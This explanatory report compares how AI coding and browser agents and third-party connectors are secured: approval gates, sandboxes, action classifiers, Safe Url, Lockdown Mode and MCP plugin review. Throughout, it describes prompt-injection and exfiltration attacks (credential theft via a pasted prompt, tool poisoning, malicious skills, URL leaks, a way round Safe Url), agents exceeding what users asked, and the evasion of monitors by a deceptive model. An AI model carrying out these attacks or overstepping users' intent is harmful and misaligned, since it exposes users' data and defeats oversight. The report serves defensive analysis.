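In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, an automatic check that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says that only limits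 on files and network connections would have prevented this.

### Who approves a command

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, while an approval gate determines whether it runs. Codex and Claude Code let users review commands themselves, allow some by rule, leave the decision to a classifier, or approve everything.

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user for approval before most actions. Codex has a setting that runs only known-safe read operations without asking. Its usual setting asks less often, because commands that stay inside the sandbox run without approval.

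An approval prompt can't protect users from code that runs before they answer it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a repository, and Claude Code ran a command from that file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

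**Allowing by rule.** Users can pre-approve particular commands. For example, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex view pull requests without approval in its own offices. Narrow rules like this are usually safe, but a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. In 5% of cases the rules allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command. The report doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff had written rules for Python.

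**Letting a classifier decide.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a classifier, instead of the user, to approve or block the agent's actions. Read-only tool calls and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. For most other actions, a second model, the classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve something, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text. A fast check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reasons about them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

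Codex's equivalent has a narrower scope. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests to leave the sandbox, while commands inside the sandbox run without this review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it applies only to actions that already needed approval.

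**Approving everything.** Claude Code's bypass mode skips nearly all prompts. Codex's full-access mode removes the sandbox as well, and OpenAI labels it "Elevated Risk". According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. An employer can block such modes, as OpenAI does for its own staff by requiring Codex to stay in the sandbox.

### Do frequent prompts make approval meaningless?

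Both companies argue that frequent prompts weaken security because people stop reading them or get so annoyed that they turn them off. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of prompts in Claude Code, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and no one attributes that to inattention. A better measure of human review is how often people stop the rare dangerous command.

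Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. It gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

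This is good evidence that attention falls as prompts add up. The study may exaggerate how careless developers are in their normal work, since the testers were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also commissioned the study and sells the alternative. But even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands, which fatigue can't explain. Fewer prompts would probably help somewhat, but would not make most people good at reviewing shell commands.

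People seem more willing to object when the question is broader. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests to run individual actions. Some of the rejected plans must be a matter of taste rather than safety, but people probably do read the plans, since they reject so many. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often, which is another way to supervise it. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will work as well with long commands and several agents running at once.

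Another response is to keep the prompts but make them much rarer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7, so only 3 of the 10,000 actions required asking the user. A user who gets so few questions may well read them, but has no say over the other actions while the agent is working.

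Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting data from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. This favours auto mode, but less clearly than the experiment does, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

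### What the classifiers miss

Auto mode looks worse in Anthropic's results from March 2026 than in the tester study. The company collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

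Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The tester study suggests that few people review that carefully, but it doesn't show that a careful expert would do worse than the classifier. Anthropic still recommends personal review for important changes to live systems.

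Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate across the full set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be hard, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other content. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without this protection, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned this comparison, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an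 older Claude model.

OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review gave similar results. It correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. For prompt injection, Trębacz and colleagues report 99.3% for three types of attack and 90.2% when they include attacks that delete or alter data. They consider many of the additional misses minor. They also warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

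Classifiers therefore work best with a sandbox behind them, and this is where the two companies' defaults differ most.

| Default on the user's computer | Codex (mid-2026) | Claude Code (October–November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off |
| Native Windows | Has a sandbox | Has no sandbox |
| Network access for commands | Off | No sandbox limit until the user turns the sandbox on |
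| Who reviews risky actions | The user, when a command needs to leave the sandbox | A classifier |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when the feature launched in March 2026. In May, the company's engineers described it as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". By November, according to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use its HIPAA settings. The sandbox remained optional. If it is on but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a user has never opened the sandbox settings, a dangerous command that the classifier misses runs with that user's full access to the computer.

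## Engineering documents: how browsers and computer control are limited

Unlike a code interpreter, a browser isn't useful without an internet connection, so developers have to limit which sites a browser agent can visit, whose accounts it uses there, and what it can do without asking. OpenAI's first browsing tool had strict limits on all three.

### The 2023 text browser

OpenAI released a text-based browser for ChatGPT in March 2023, along with the code interpreter. The browser could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, and couldn't submit forms, so it couldn't place an order or post a comment. OpenAI ran the browser separately from the rest of its systems and retrieved pages through Microsoft's Bing, which has a safe mode that filters out problematic content.

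OpenAI's browser also identified itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User", in the line of text that every browser sends to name the program making a request. It obeyed robots.txt, a file in which many websites list the pages that automated programs should avoid, though compliance is voluntary. As a result, users sometimes saw a "click failed" message. OpenAI also published the network addresses its requests came from, so site owners could check whether a visitor using that name really was ChatGPT.

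OpenAI said that allowing only GET requests reduced some risks without eliminating them. A GET request can still send data out, because a web address can end with extra text that the website's owner can read. If an attacker gets an agent to fetch an address on the attacker's site that ends in the user's phone number, the attacker receives the number even though the agent never submitted a form.

### Whose accounts the agent uses

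Today's agents click, type, fill in forms and work in signed-in accounts. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the paper reporting MIT's survey of thirty agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider browser agents riskier than assistants that only search the web. Browser agents can run in the background, start when an event triggers them, and carry out transactions.

OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three designs that work on the user's machine, through desktop apps, a browser built into the ChatGPT app, or the user's own Chrome. OpenAI's cloud browser is a fourth design. The table compares the main products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but omits Microsoft's agents and Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity.

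| Product | Whose signed-in accounts | What needs the user's approval by default | Watching and interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Its own; the user signs in to each site | New websites; bookings, payments and other commitments | Progress appears in the chat; the user can take over |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Its own, separate from Chrome | New websites; purchases, deletions, messages, sharing personal data | The user sees the same page |
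| Codex Chrome extension | The user's own Chrome | New websites; any use of browsing history | Works in grouped tabs in the user's Chrome |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Financial sites; downloads, permanent deletions, entering sensitive data | The user can follow the tab and stop the task |
| Claude computer use | Those in any app the user approves | Each new app | The user can stop it at any point |
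| Gemini in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Banking and medical sites; sign-ins, purchases, messages | A log lists each step; the user can take over |

A separate browser limits what a hijacked agent can reach. ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't use the cookies, saved passwords or open tabs in the user's own browser. If the user has signed in only to a parcel company's site in the cloud browser, that is the only account at risk. But sign-ins last until they expire or the user clears them, so the number of exposed accounts can grow over time.

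Claude Cowork's built-in browser is also separate until the user imports cookies. According to Anthropic, every site on the import list starts out selected. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says that banking, email and single sign-on sites are left out unless the user includes them. This exception is sensible because access to someone's email is often enough to reset their other passwords.

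An agent in the user's own Chrome has access to all the accounts signed in there. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents this access as the product's purpose, since many internal dashboards and supplier portals have no connector. OpenAI's extension works the same way, and *Codex Chrome extension* warns users that Chrome may ask them to let the extension read and change their data on all websites. Once they agree, they rely on OpenAI's own prompts and lists of blocked sites to limit the agent.

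All three companies offer ways to keep passwords away from the model. Before ChatGPT shows the cloud browser's sign-in form, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that, with the user's permission, Google Password Manager can sign in for Gemini without sharing the password. Claude in Chrome can use 1Password in a similar way.

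Computer control gives an agent the widest access. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and operates the screen directly only if neither works. No sandbox separates Claude from the user's apps. Claude has to ask before using each app, and some apps, including trading and cryptocurrency apps, are blocked by default.

These app permissions are imperfect. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude, but the link still opens and sends a GET request, which could leak data in the same way as the 2023 browser.

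### What needs approval, and what is forbidden

OpenAI treats permission to use a website as separate from permission to act on it. Even if a user has told ChatGPT that it may always use a travel site, it should still ask before confirming a booking. In the desktop browser, ChatGPT must also explain what sensitive information it is about to share, with whom and why, and then ask immediately before sending it. OpenAI adds that text from a website does not count as permission for any of this.

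The companies differ most on purchases. ChatGPT can make a payment once the user confirms it. Gemini can fill a shopping basket, but 9to5Google (2026) reported that the user has to press the buy button. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids purchases altogether, as well as creating accounts and trading shares.

Anthropic has loosened some of its other rules. It blocked financial websites entirely in the 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome, but Claude can now use them with permission. An apparently earlier copy of Anthropic's permissions guide forbids Claude from permanently deleting files or emails, while the current guide allows this if the user explicitly agrees. The current guide doesn't mention the change, and a customer who read only the earlier copy could still be relying on the old rule.

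Anthropic's current pages are also inconsistent with each other. Under the permissions guide, Claude may enter sensitive information into a website with the user's permission, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" among Claude's prohibited actions.

It is also unclear how Anthropic enforces these rules. For computer use, it says similar limits are "part of how Claude is trained and instructed" and are not absolute. Claude in Chrome has a mode that skips all approvals, in which nothing automatically checks Claude's actions, yet the guide says Claude still needs explicit permission for deletions. Presumably this depends on the model itself asking. A hidden instruction might stop a model from asking, but it could not override a fixed list of blocked sites.

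Google's documents differ on how reliably Chrome's agent stops before important actions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for business customers, says that Chrome requires human approval before "any high-stakes action". Parker's wording is safer to rely on, because Berschadski doesn't describe any improvement to the safeguard in the eight months between the posts, though Google may have made one. Parker is more definite about banking and medical sites, saying that Chrome checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user before opening the site.

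### A second model that checks each action

Google and Anthropic both use a second model to check what the agent is about to do. Google calls its version the User Alignment Critic. The main model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking a button. The critic receives a description of the proposed action, but not the unfiltered page, and judges whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, it gives the main model feedback for making a new plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user.

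The critic doesn't read the page, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly. But it also has less context, so a click on "Confirm" might look harmless in a description even if the page makes clear that it will cancel a flight. Parker accepts this but argues that the critic's job is also simpler, since it only approves or rejects.

Anthropic instead uses two layers of protection in Claude in Chrome. A set of classifiers scans web content for hidden instructions and warns Claude when it finds a likely attack. Another classifier reviews each proposed action, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic says this second classifier receives the latest screenshot, which may help it identify what a button does but may also contain an attacker's text. In Anthropic's own tests, almost no attacks got past both layers, though this result depends heavily on the details of the tests.

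### Limits on combining websites

Browsers have long prevented one website from reading data that belongs to another. A shopping site open in one tab can't read the bank statement in the next. A browser agent weakens this protection because it can read the statement and type its contents into the shopping site.

Google's approach limits each task to a set of relevant *origins*, which are roughly individual websites. In Parker's full design, some origins are read-only, while on others the agent can also click and type. If a user asks Gemini to buy the ingredients for a recipe, for example, the cooking site could be read-only and the grocery site writable, while the user's bank would be in neither group. If a comment under the recipe told Gemini to open the bank's website, a separate check that has no access to the comment would have to approve the site first. Chrome would also withhold unrelated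 embedded content, such as adverts, from Gemini.

This doesn't prevent every leak. The agent can still pass information from the sites it may read to the sites where it may type, and an attacker may be able to post a review on the grocery site itself. The first version was also simpler than the full design, as it tracked only the writable group and so didn't separate sites the agent could only read from those where it could act. Berschadski repeated in August 2026 that Chrome limits agents to relevant sites, but didn't say whether Google had added the read-only group.

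Google says outsiders will be able to audit this part of the design because it runs in the browser on the user's machine. The company offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

### Can anyone keep watching?

OpenAI's earlier agents relied heavily on supervision. On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent in Atlas paused to make sure the user was watching. When Atlas came out, Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing". The agent also couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions.

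Newer products are designed to run with less user supervision. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs a sign-in or a confirmation. On recent Macs, Claude operates apps in background windows by default while the user does something else. Reduced supervision may not weaken protection much, since few of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command even when they could see it.

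People who don't watch an agent work need a good record to check afterwards. Gemini in Chrome lists each step in a work log, and Chrome's history marks background pages that the agent visited. OpenAI stores only the Chrome extension activity that becomes part of the conversation, such as page text, screenshots and tool calls, and doesn't keep a separate, complete record. This is better for privacy but could make an attack harder to investigate.

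### Safe Url, step by step

Safe Url is OpenAI's defence against leaks through web addresses. In the earlier mail example, the courier's notice might tell the assistant to load an image from the attacker's website, using an address that ends with the text of a private email. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains what should happen next:

1. Before the agent loads the image, OpenAI's software looks up the full address in an index of public web addresses. A crawler builds this index by visiting public pages, and it has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
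2. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. The address existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
3. If the address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user. The warning shows the link and explains that it may contain information from the conversation.

The attacker's address contains the text of a private email, so it shouldn't be in the index and the image won't load automatically.

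OpenAI considered allowing well-known websites, but many of these can redirect visitors to other sites, including an attacker's. A short list of approved sites would also produce so many warnings that people might start clicking through them without thinking.

Safe Url tests whether an address is public and infers from this whether it is safe, although OpenAI's later description makes it sound as if the software recognises private information. It will probably flag some harmless private links, such as a customer's own parcel-tracking page. It might also miss an attacker who publishes one page for each letter of the alphabet, waits for the crawler to index them, and then gets the agent to spell out a password by visiting the matching pages in order. OpenAI doesn't discuss this attack in its explanation, but says it monitors for ways around the check.

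OpenAI says Safe Url doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. It also covers only data in the address itself, so a different safeguard has to stop a hijacked agent from typing the private email into a web form.

It is hard to tell which current products have this protection. In March 2026, OpenAI said Safe Url applied to Atlas and deep research, a feature that searches many sources to write a report. Atlas has since closed, and OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention Safe Url. Gemini in Chrome has a similar check that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

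### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that mostly stops ChatGPT from using the live web, which Safe Url still allows. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most people don't need it and recommends it for users such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

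According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off deep research and agent mode. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't connect to the network. Users can still upload files and generate images. For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks actions in connected apps and live access to outside services where these conflict with its protections.

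Web browsing still works, but only with cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. When ChatGPT reads a cached page, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so even if a hidden instruction makes the model request an address full of private data, the attacker's server never receives it. Because of this restriction, search results may be out of date or missing.

OpenAI calls these restrictions "deterministic" without defining the word. Its post on prompt injection uses the example of a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so separate software caps the refund, however persuasive the customer is. The tools that Lockdown Mode blocks likewise stay off even if an attack has manipulated the model. A classifier has to recognise each attack and will sometimes fail.

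A deterministic block prevents leaks only through the route it closes. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps or unanticipated combinations of features. In workspaces managed by an employer, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so its protection depends heavily on which apps the administrator allows. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. Hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

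Willison (2026) argued that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against determined attackers. That seems right, and OpenAI nearly admits this when it says that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some of the risks of network access.

### "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI introduced a warning label, "Elevated Risk", for such features at the same time. The label appears beside the setting that gives Codex network access, for example. In the Chrome extension, it marks access to browsing history and the option to use any website without asking. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that prompt injection is the most common risk behind the label and that OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover labelled features.

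OpenAI's announcement says that it "will" remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The help page says only that it "may" do so. Neither document gives a test that a feature must pass or an acceptable rate of successful attacks. If OpenAI removes a label, outsiders will know that its judgement of the risk has changed, but they can't check that judgement unless OpenAI also publishes its evidence.

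### How websites can recognise an agent

A website's owner may also want to know whether a visitor is an agent. OpenAI's 2023 browser identified itself with a text name that any other program could copy. Published network addresses help, but they don't work for an agent in the user's own Chrome, because its requests come from the same computer as the user's.

An agent can identify itself more reliably by signing its requests. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details such as the destination and the time, and the website checks it with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature, or reuse an old one later or on another site. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, defines a common format for these signatures.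 A valid signature identifies whoever holds the key, but it doesn't show that a user asked for the visit or that nobody has hijacked the agent.

Staufer and colleagues found that most of the thirty agents in their index don't, by default, disclose to third parties that they are AI. Signing requests is presumably rarer still. One likely reason is that websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. OpenAI warns that some websites may refuse its cloud browser even though they work normally in the user's own browser, and it gives site owners instructions for allowing it. A developer that signs its agent's requests could therefore have a less useful product than a competitor whose agent passes for a person. Signing also brings little benefit until many websites check signatures.

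Whether agents should obey robots.txt is also unsettled. Website owners have mainly used the file to control crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. A developer can argue that an agent acting for one person is more like that person's browser, while a site owner can reply that nobody sees the adverts when an agent visits. Disputes about agents' access have already reached the courts. OpenAI's 2023 browser obeyed robots.txt even though it fetched pages only for users. OpenAI's help page for its cloud browser says that each website decides whether to allow it, but doesn't mention the file. Anthropic forbids Claude in Chrome from bypassing captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated visitors out, so site owners can at least use captchas to exclude it.

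## Third-party plugins and connectors: how they attach and what surveys found

OpenAI and Anthropic build their own browsers and code interpreters, so they can test and fix these tools. A tool that reads a team's Slack messages or orders groceries usually comes from an outside company, which can change it at any time. The assistant's developer decides how such tools connect and which ones to list in its directory.

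### The 2023 plugins

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023, alongside its own browser and code interpreter. Expedia, Instacart, Slack and nine other companies built the first third-party plugins. OpenAI started with a small group of users and invited other plugin developers from a waitlist.

To make a plugin, a company set up an API for the model to call and wrote a specification of it. The company also wrote a *manifest*, a short file that described the plugin to ChatGPT. The manifest contained the plugin's name, the address of the specification, the sign-in method, a contact email and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. In OpenAI's sample, a to-do list manager, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs". These are nearly the same, but a company could write something quite different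 for the model, and a user who read only the first description wouldn't know.

Users chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT then put the documentation for those plugins into the model's context. The plugins ran on the outside companies' servers, so a company could change what its plugin did without editing the manifest.

Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly when a plugin was operating. It didn't publish success rates or specify the restrictions.

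OpenAI also released the code for a plugin that searches an organisation's own documents. It considered privacy the main risk, because the plugin only retrieves text and has no effect on the outside world. That is true of the plugin alone, but if a user also enabled a plugin that could send messages, a hijacked model could copy text from the documents into a message.

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could set up with their own instructions and share. A custom GPT could connect to outside services through *actions*, which used the same kind of API specification as plugins. OpenAI shut down plugins the following spring. Plugin users had picked each outside service, but a custom GPT's builder picked them for its users, so someone who opened a stranger's GPT could end up sending data to a company they had never heard of.

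OpenAI predicted in 2023 that open standards for connecting models to services would emerge. Anthropic's MCP became such a standard, and OpenAI adopted it in 2025. An outside company can now build one MCP server and offer it to users of Claude, ChatGPT and many other assistants.

### An MCP connection, step by step

Suppose that the user of the mail assistant from the earlier example wants to track parcels, and that the courier runs an MCP server.

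1. The user finds the courier's connector in the assistant's directory, or enters the server's web address. The scaffold contacts the server, and the two agree on a version of the protocol.
2. The scaffold opens the courier's sign-in page. The user logs in and approves a list of *scopes*, which are permissions such as viewing deliveries or changing a delivery address. The courier issues a token limited to those scopes.
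3. The scaffold asks the server for its tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description, the inputs it takes and sometimes a label, such as "read-only". The scaffold puts these into the model's context.
4. The user asks where a parcel is. The model writes a call with the tracking number, and the scaffold applies its approval rules and sends the call to the server with the token.
5. The server looks up the parcel and returns the result, which the scaffold adds to the context.

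Some servers list their tools before the user signs in. Others run on the user's computer and may use a saved key instead of a sign-in page.

The user takes part in the first two steps and perhaps approves the call in the fourth. Most users never read the descriptions in the third. The server can also return different tools under the same connector name the next time the scaffold requests the list.

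### Descriptions written by strangers

The courier writes the text that explains its tool to the model. A dishonest courier could write that the tool finds parcels, then add that the model should search the user's mail for recent orders and paste the messages into a "notes" field before calling it. A model that complied would send private emails to the courier as part of an ordinary request to find a parcel. Security researchers call this form of prompt injection *tool poisoning*.

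Poisoned descriptions are harder to deal with than the hidden line in the courier's email. The email reaches the model only if the model opens it, while the description enters the context as soon as the connector is on, even if the model never calls the tool. Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore tool descriptions, since it needs them to use the tools. With OpenAI's models, the descriptions of programmers' own tools are placed in the system message, next to the instructions the model is supposed to obey.

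An MCP server can also send the model general instructions. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study by a company that sells connector monitoring, reports that ChatGPT added a field for such instructions in spring 2026. By the end of June, 283 connectors had started using it. Most used it to help the model work with the connector. Aleph's connector, for example, instructs the model to call a feedback tool whenever another tool returns wrong or incomplete results. Aleph probably wants this feedback to fix faults, but PromptArmor points out that it could contain sensitive data that the user was working with.

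### Skills and packaged plugins

A *skill* is a folder of instructions that a model can load for a particular kind of task. OpenAI added skills to Codex in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog*, each folder must contain a text file called SKILL.md and can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The user can call a skill by name or let Codex choose one that suits the request. A team can also share a skill with everyone on a project by saving it in the project's repository, so a programmer may receive a skill just by copying the repository.

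The word "plugin" now usually means a package that combines skills with other parts. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor code editor) published a shared format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on August 6, 2026. Microsoft's GitHub supports the format in the command-line version of its Copilot coding agent.

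The shared format covers only skills and MCP servers. Plugins can also include *hooks*, commands that the scaffold runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Hooks work differently in each agent, so under the format, plugin authors put each agent's hooks in a separate folder, which other agents ignore. A security team that tested a plugin in one agent might therefore miss a harmful hook that runs only in another.

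Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins for Claude Code run without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. The user agrees once, at installation, and after that a skill can start a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, without the user approving each step. Claude Code's optional sandbox would confine only the shell commands in that chain.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises two studies of how many skills are dangerous. The security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. These figures are compatible because Snyk also counted mistakes, such as a password left in a file, while the second study counted only confirmed malware. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for more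 than half of the 157.

Once a user loads a malicious skill, the attack is likely to succeed. Vaughan cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files, in which attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. These rates are much higher than those for hidden instructions in web pages. One likely reason is that a skill consists of instructions the model is meant to follow, so the attacker doesn't have to trick the model into treating data as a command.

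### Who checks a tool before users get it

In 2023 OpenAI could limit plugins to companies it had invited. PromptArmor counted 1,014 third-party connectors in ChatGPT in early May 2026 and 1,933 at the end of June. The number of tools in those connectors rose from 7,148 to 20,214. If OpenAI reviewed every new tool by hand, it would have had to check about 13,000 in under two months. Claude's directory grew more slowly, from 428 connectors to 535.

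Labels can make this easier for the people who choose connectors. ChatGPT's directory separates actions that only read data from those that write it, and marks some as "destructive" because they can delete or overwrite something. At the end of June, 2,415 of ChatGPT's tools had this label. PromptArmor attributes the label to OpenAI but doesn't explain how OpenAI assigns or checks it. Under MCP, the company that runs the server can supply the labels, so their reliability depends on who checked them.

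For some tools, even an accurate label isn't very useful. PromptArmor lists a Claude connector from Jentic that connects to more than 10,000 APIs through three tools. One searches for an API, another loads its details, and the third, "execute", calls it. "Execute" could check the weather or delete a customer's records, depending on the API. Jentic could also add a thousand APIs without changing its list of tools.

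The company behind a connector may also pass data to others. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to call a second AI service. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Russian for "Think you know what permissions you gave your AI agent?"), gives the example of Zoom, which may pass a search for a meeting to outside models. According to Antipov, Anthropic warns that connected services handle data under their own rules and that Claude's regional settings don't apply to them. A customer who chose Claude because it could process data in Europe might lose that protection by adding a connector.

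The plugin system for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent is much more open than a directory. It has one built-in *marketplace*, or catalogue of plugins, but anyone can create another by saving a list of plugins in a repository. GitHub's instructions for doing so don't include an approval step or an identity check. Users can also install a plugin directly from any Git address. To remove an unsafe marketplace, users must either uninstall its plugins first or choose an option that removes everything together.

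This leaves much of the checking to employers. GitHub (2026) lets them define marketplaces for their staff and install chosen plugins automatically when an employee signs in. Employees can't override these settings on their own computers. Central control makes it easier to keep bad plugins out, but a bad plugin that an administrator approves can reach the whole workforce without anyone else choosing it. For Claude, PromptArmor notes that administrators can enable or delete each connector.

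### What changed in six weeks

An approval covers a tool as it was when it was approved. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT to see how long such approvals stay accurate.

PromptArmor found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) had changed in some way in those six weeks, including changes as small as a reworded description. The headline of Antipov's article makes the stronger claim that a third of the connectors changed their permissions.

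| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began sending instructions to the model | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the endpoints they communicate over | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained a tool that can write | 21 |
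| Tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |

Three connectors seem to account for 57 of the 86 new scopes. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added 8. If PromptArmor counted scopes the same way throughout, at most 32 connectors, or about 1%, requested new scopes.

But a connector can become more powerful without a new scope. If a user has already let a file service edit documents, the service may be able to add a tool that deletes them without sending the user back to the sign-in page. Miro's connector for Claude went from one write tool to 15. Dropbox's went from eight tools to 24, and from no destructive tools to four. The share of connectors whose powers grew is therefore between 1% and 37%. PromptArmor could narrow this range by publishing how many connectors gained any write tool, but it gives that number only for the 21 that previously had none.

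The 37% may also understate how quickly established connectors change. The two directories together listed 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. PromptArmor's total of 2,517 is larger than both counts, so it must include many connectors that were added partway through the period and had less time to change.

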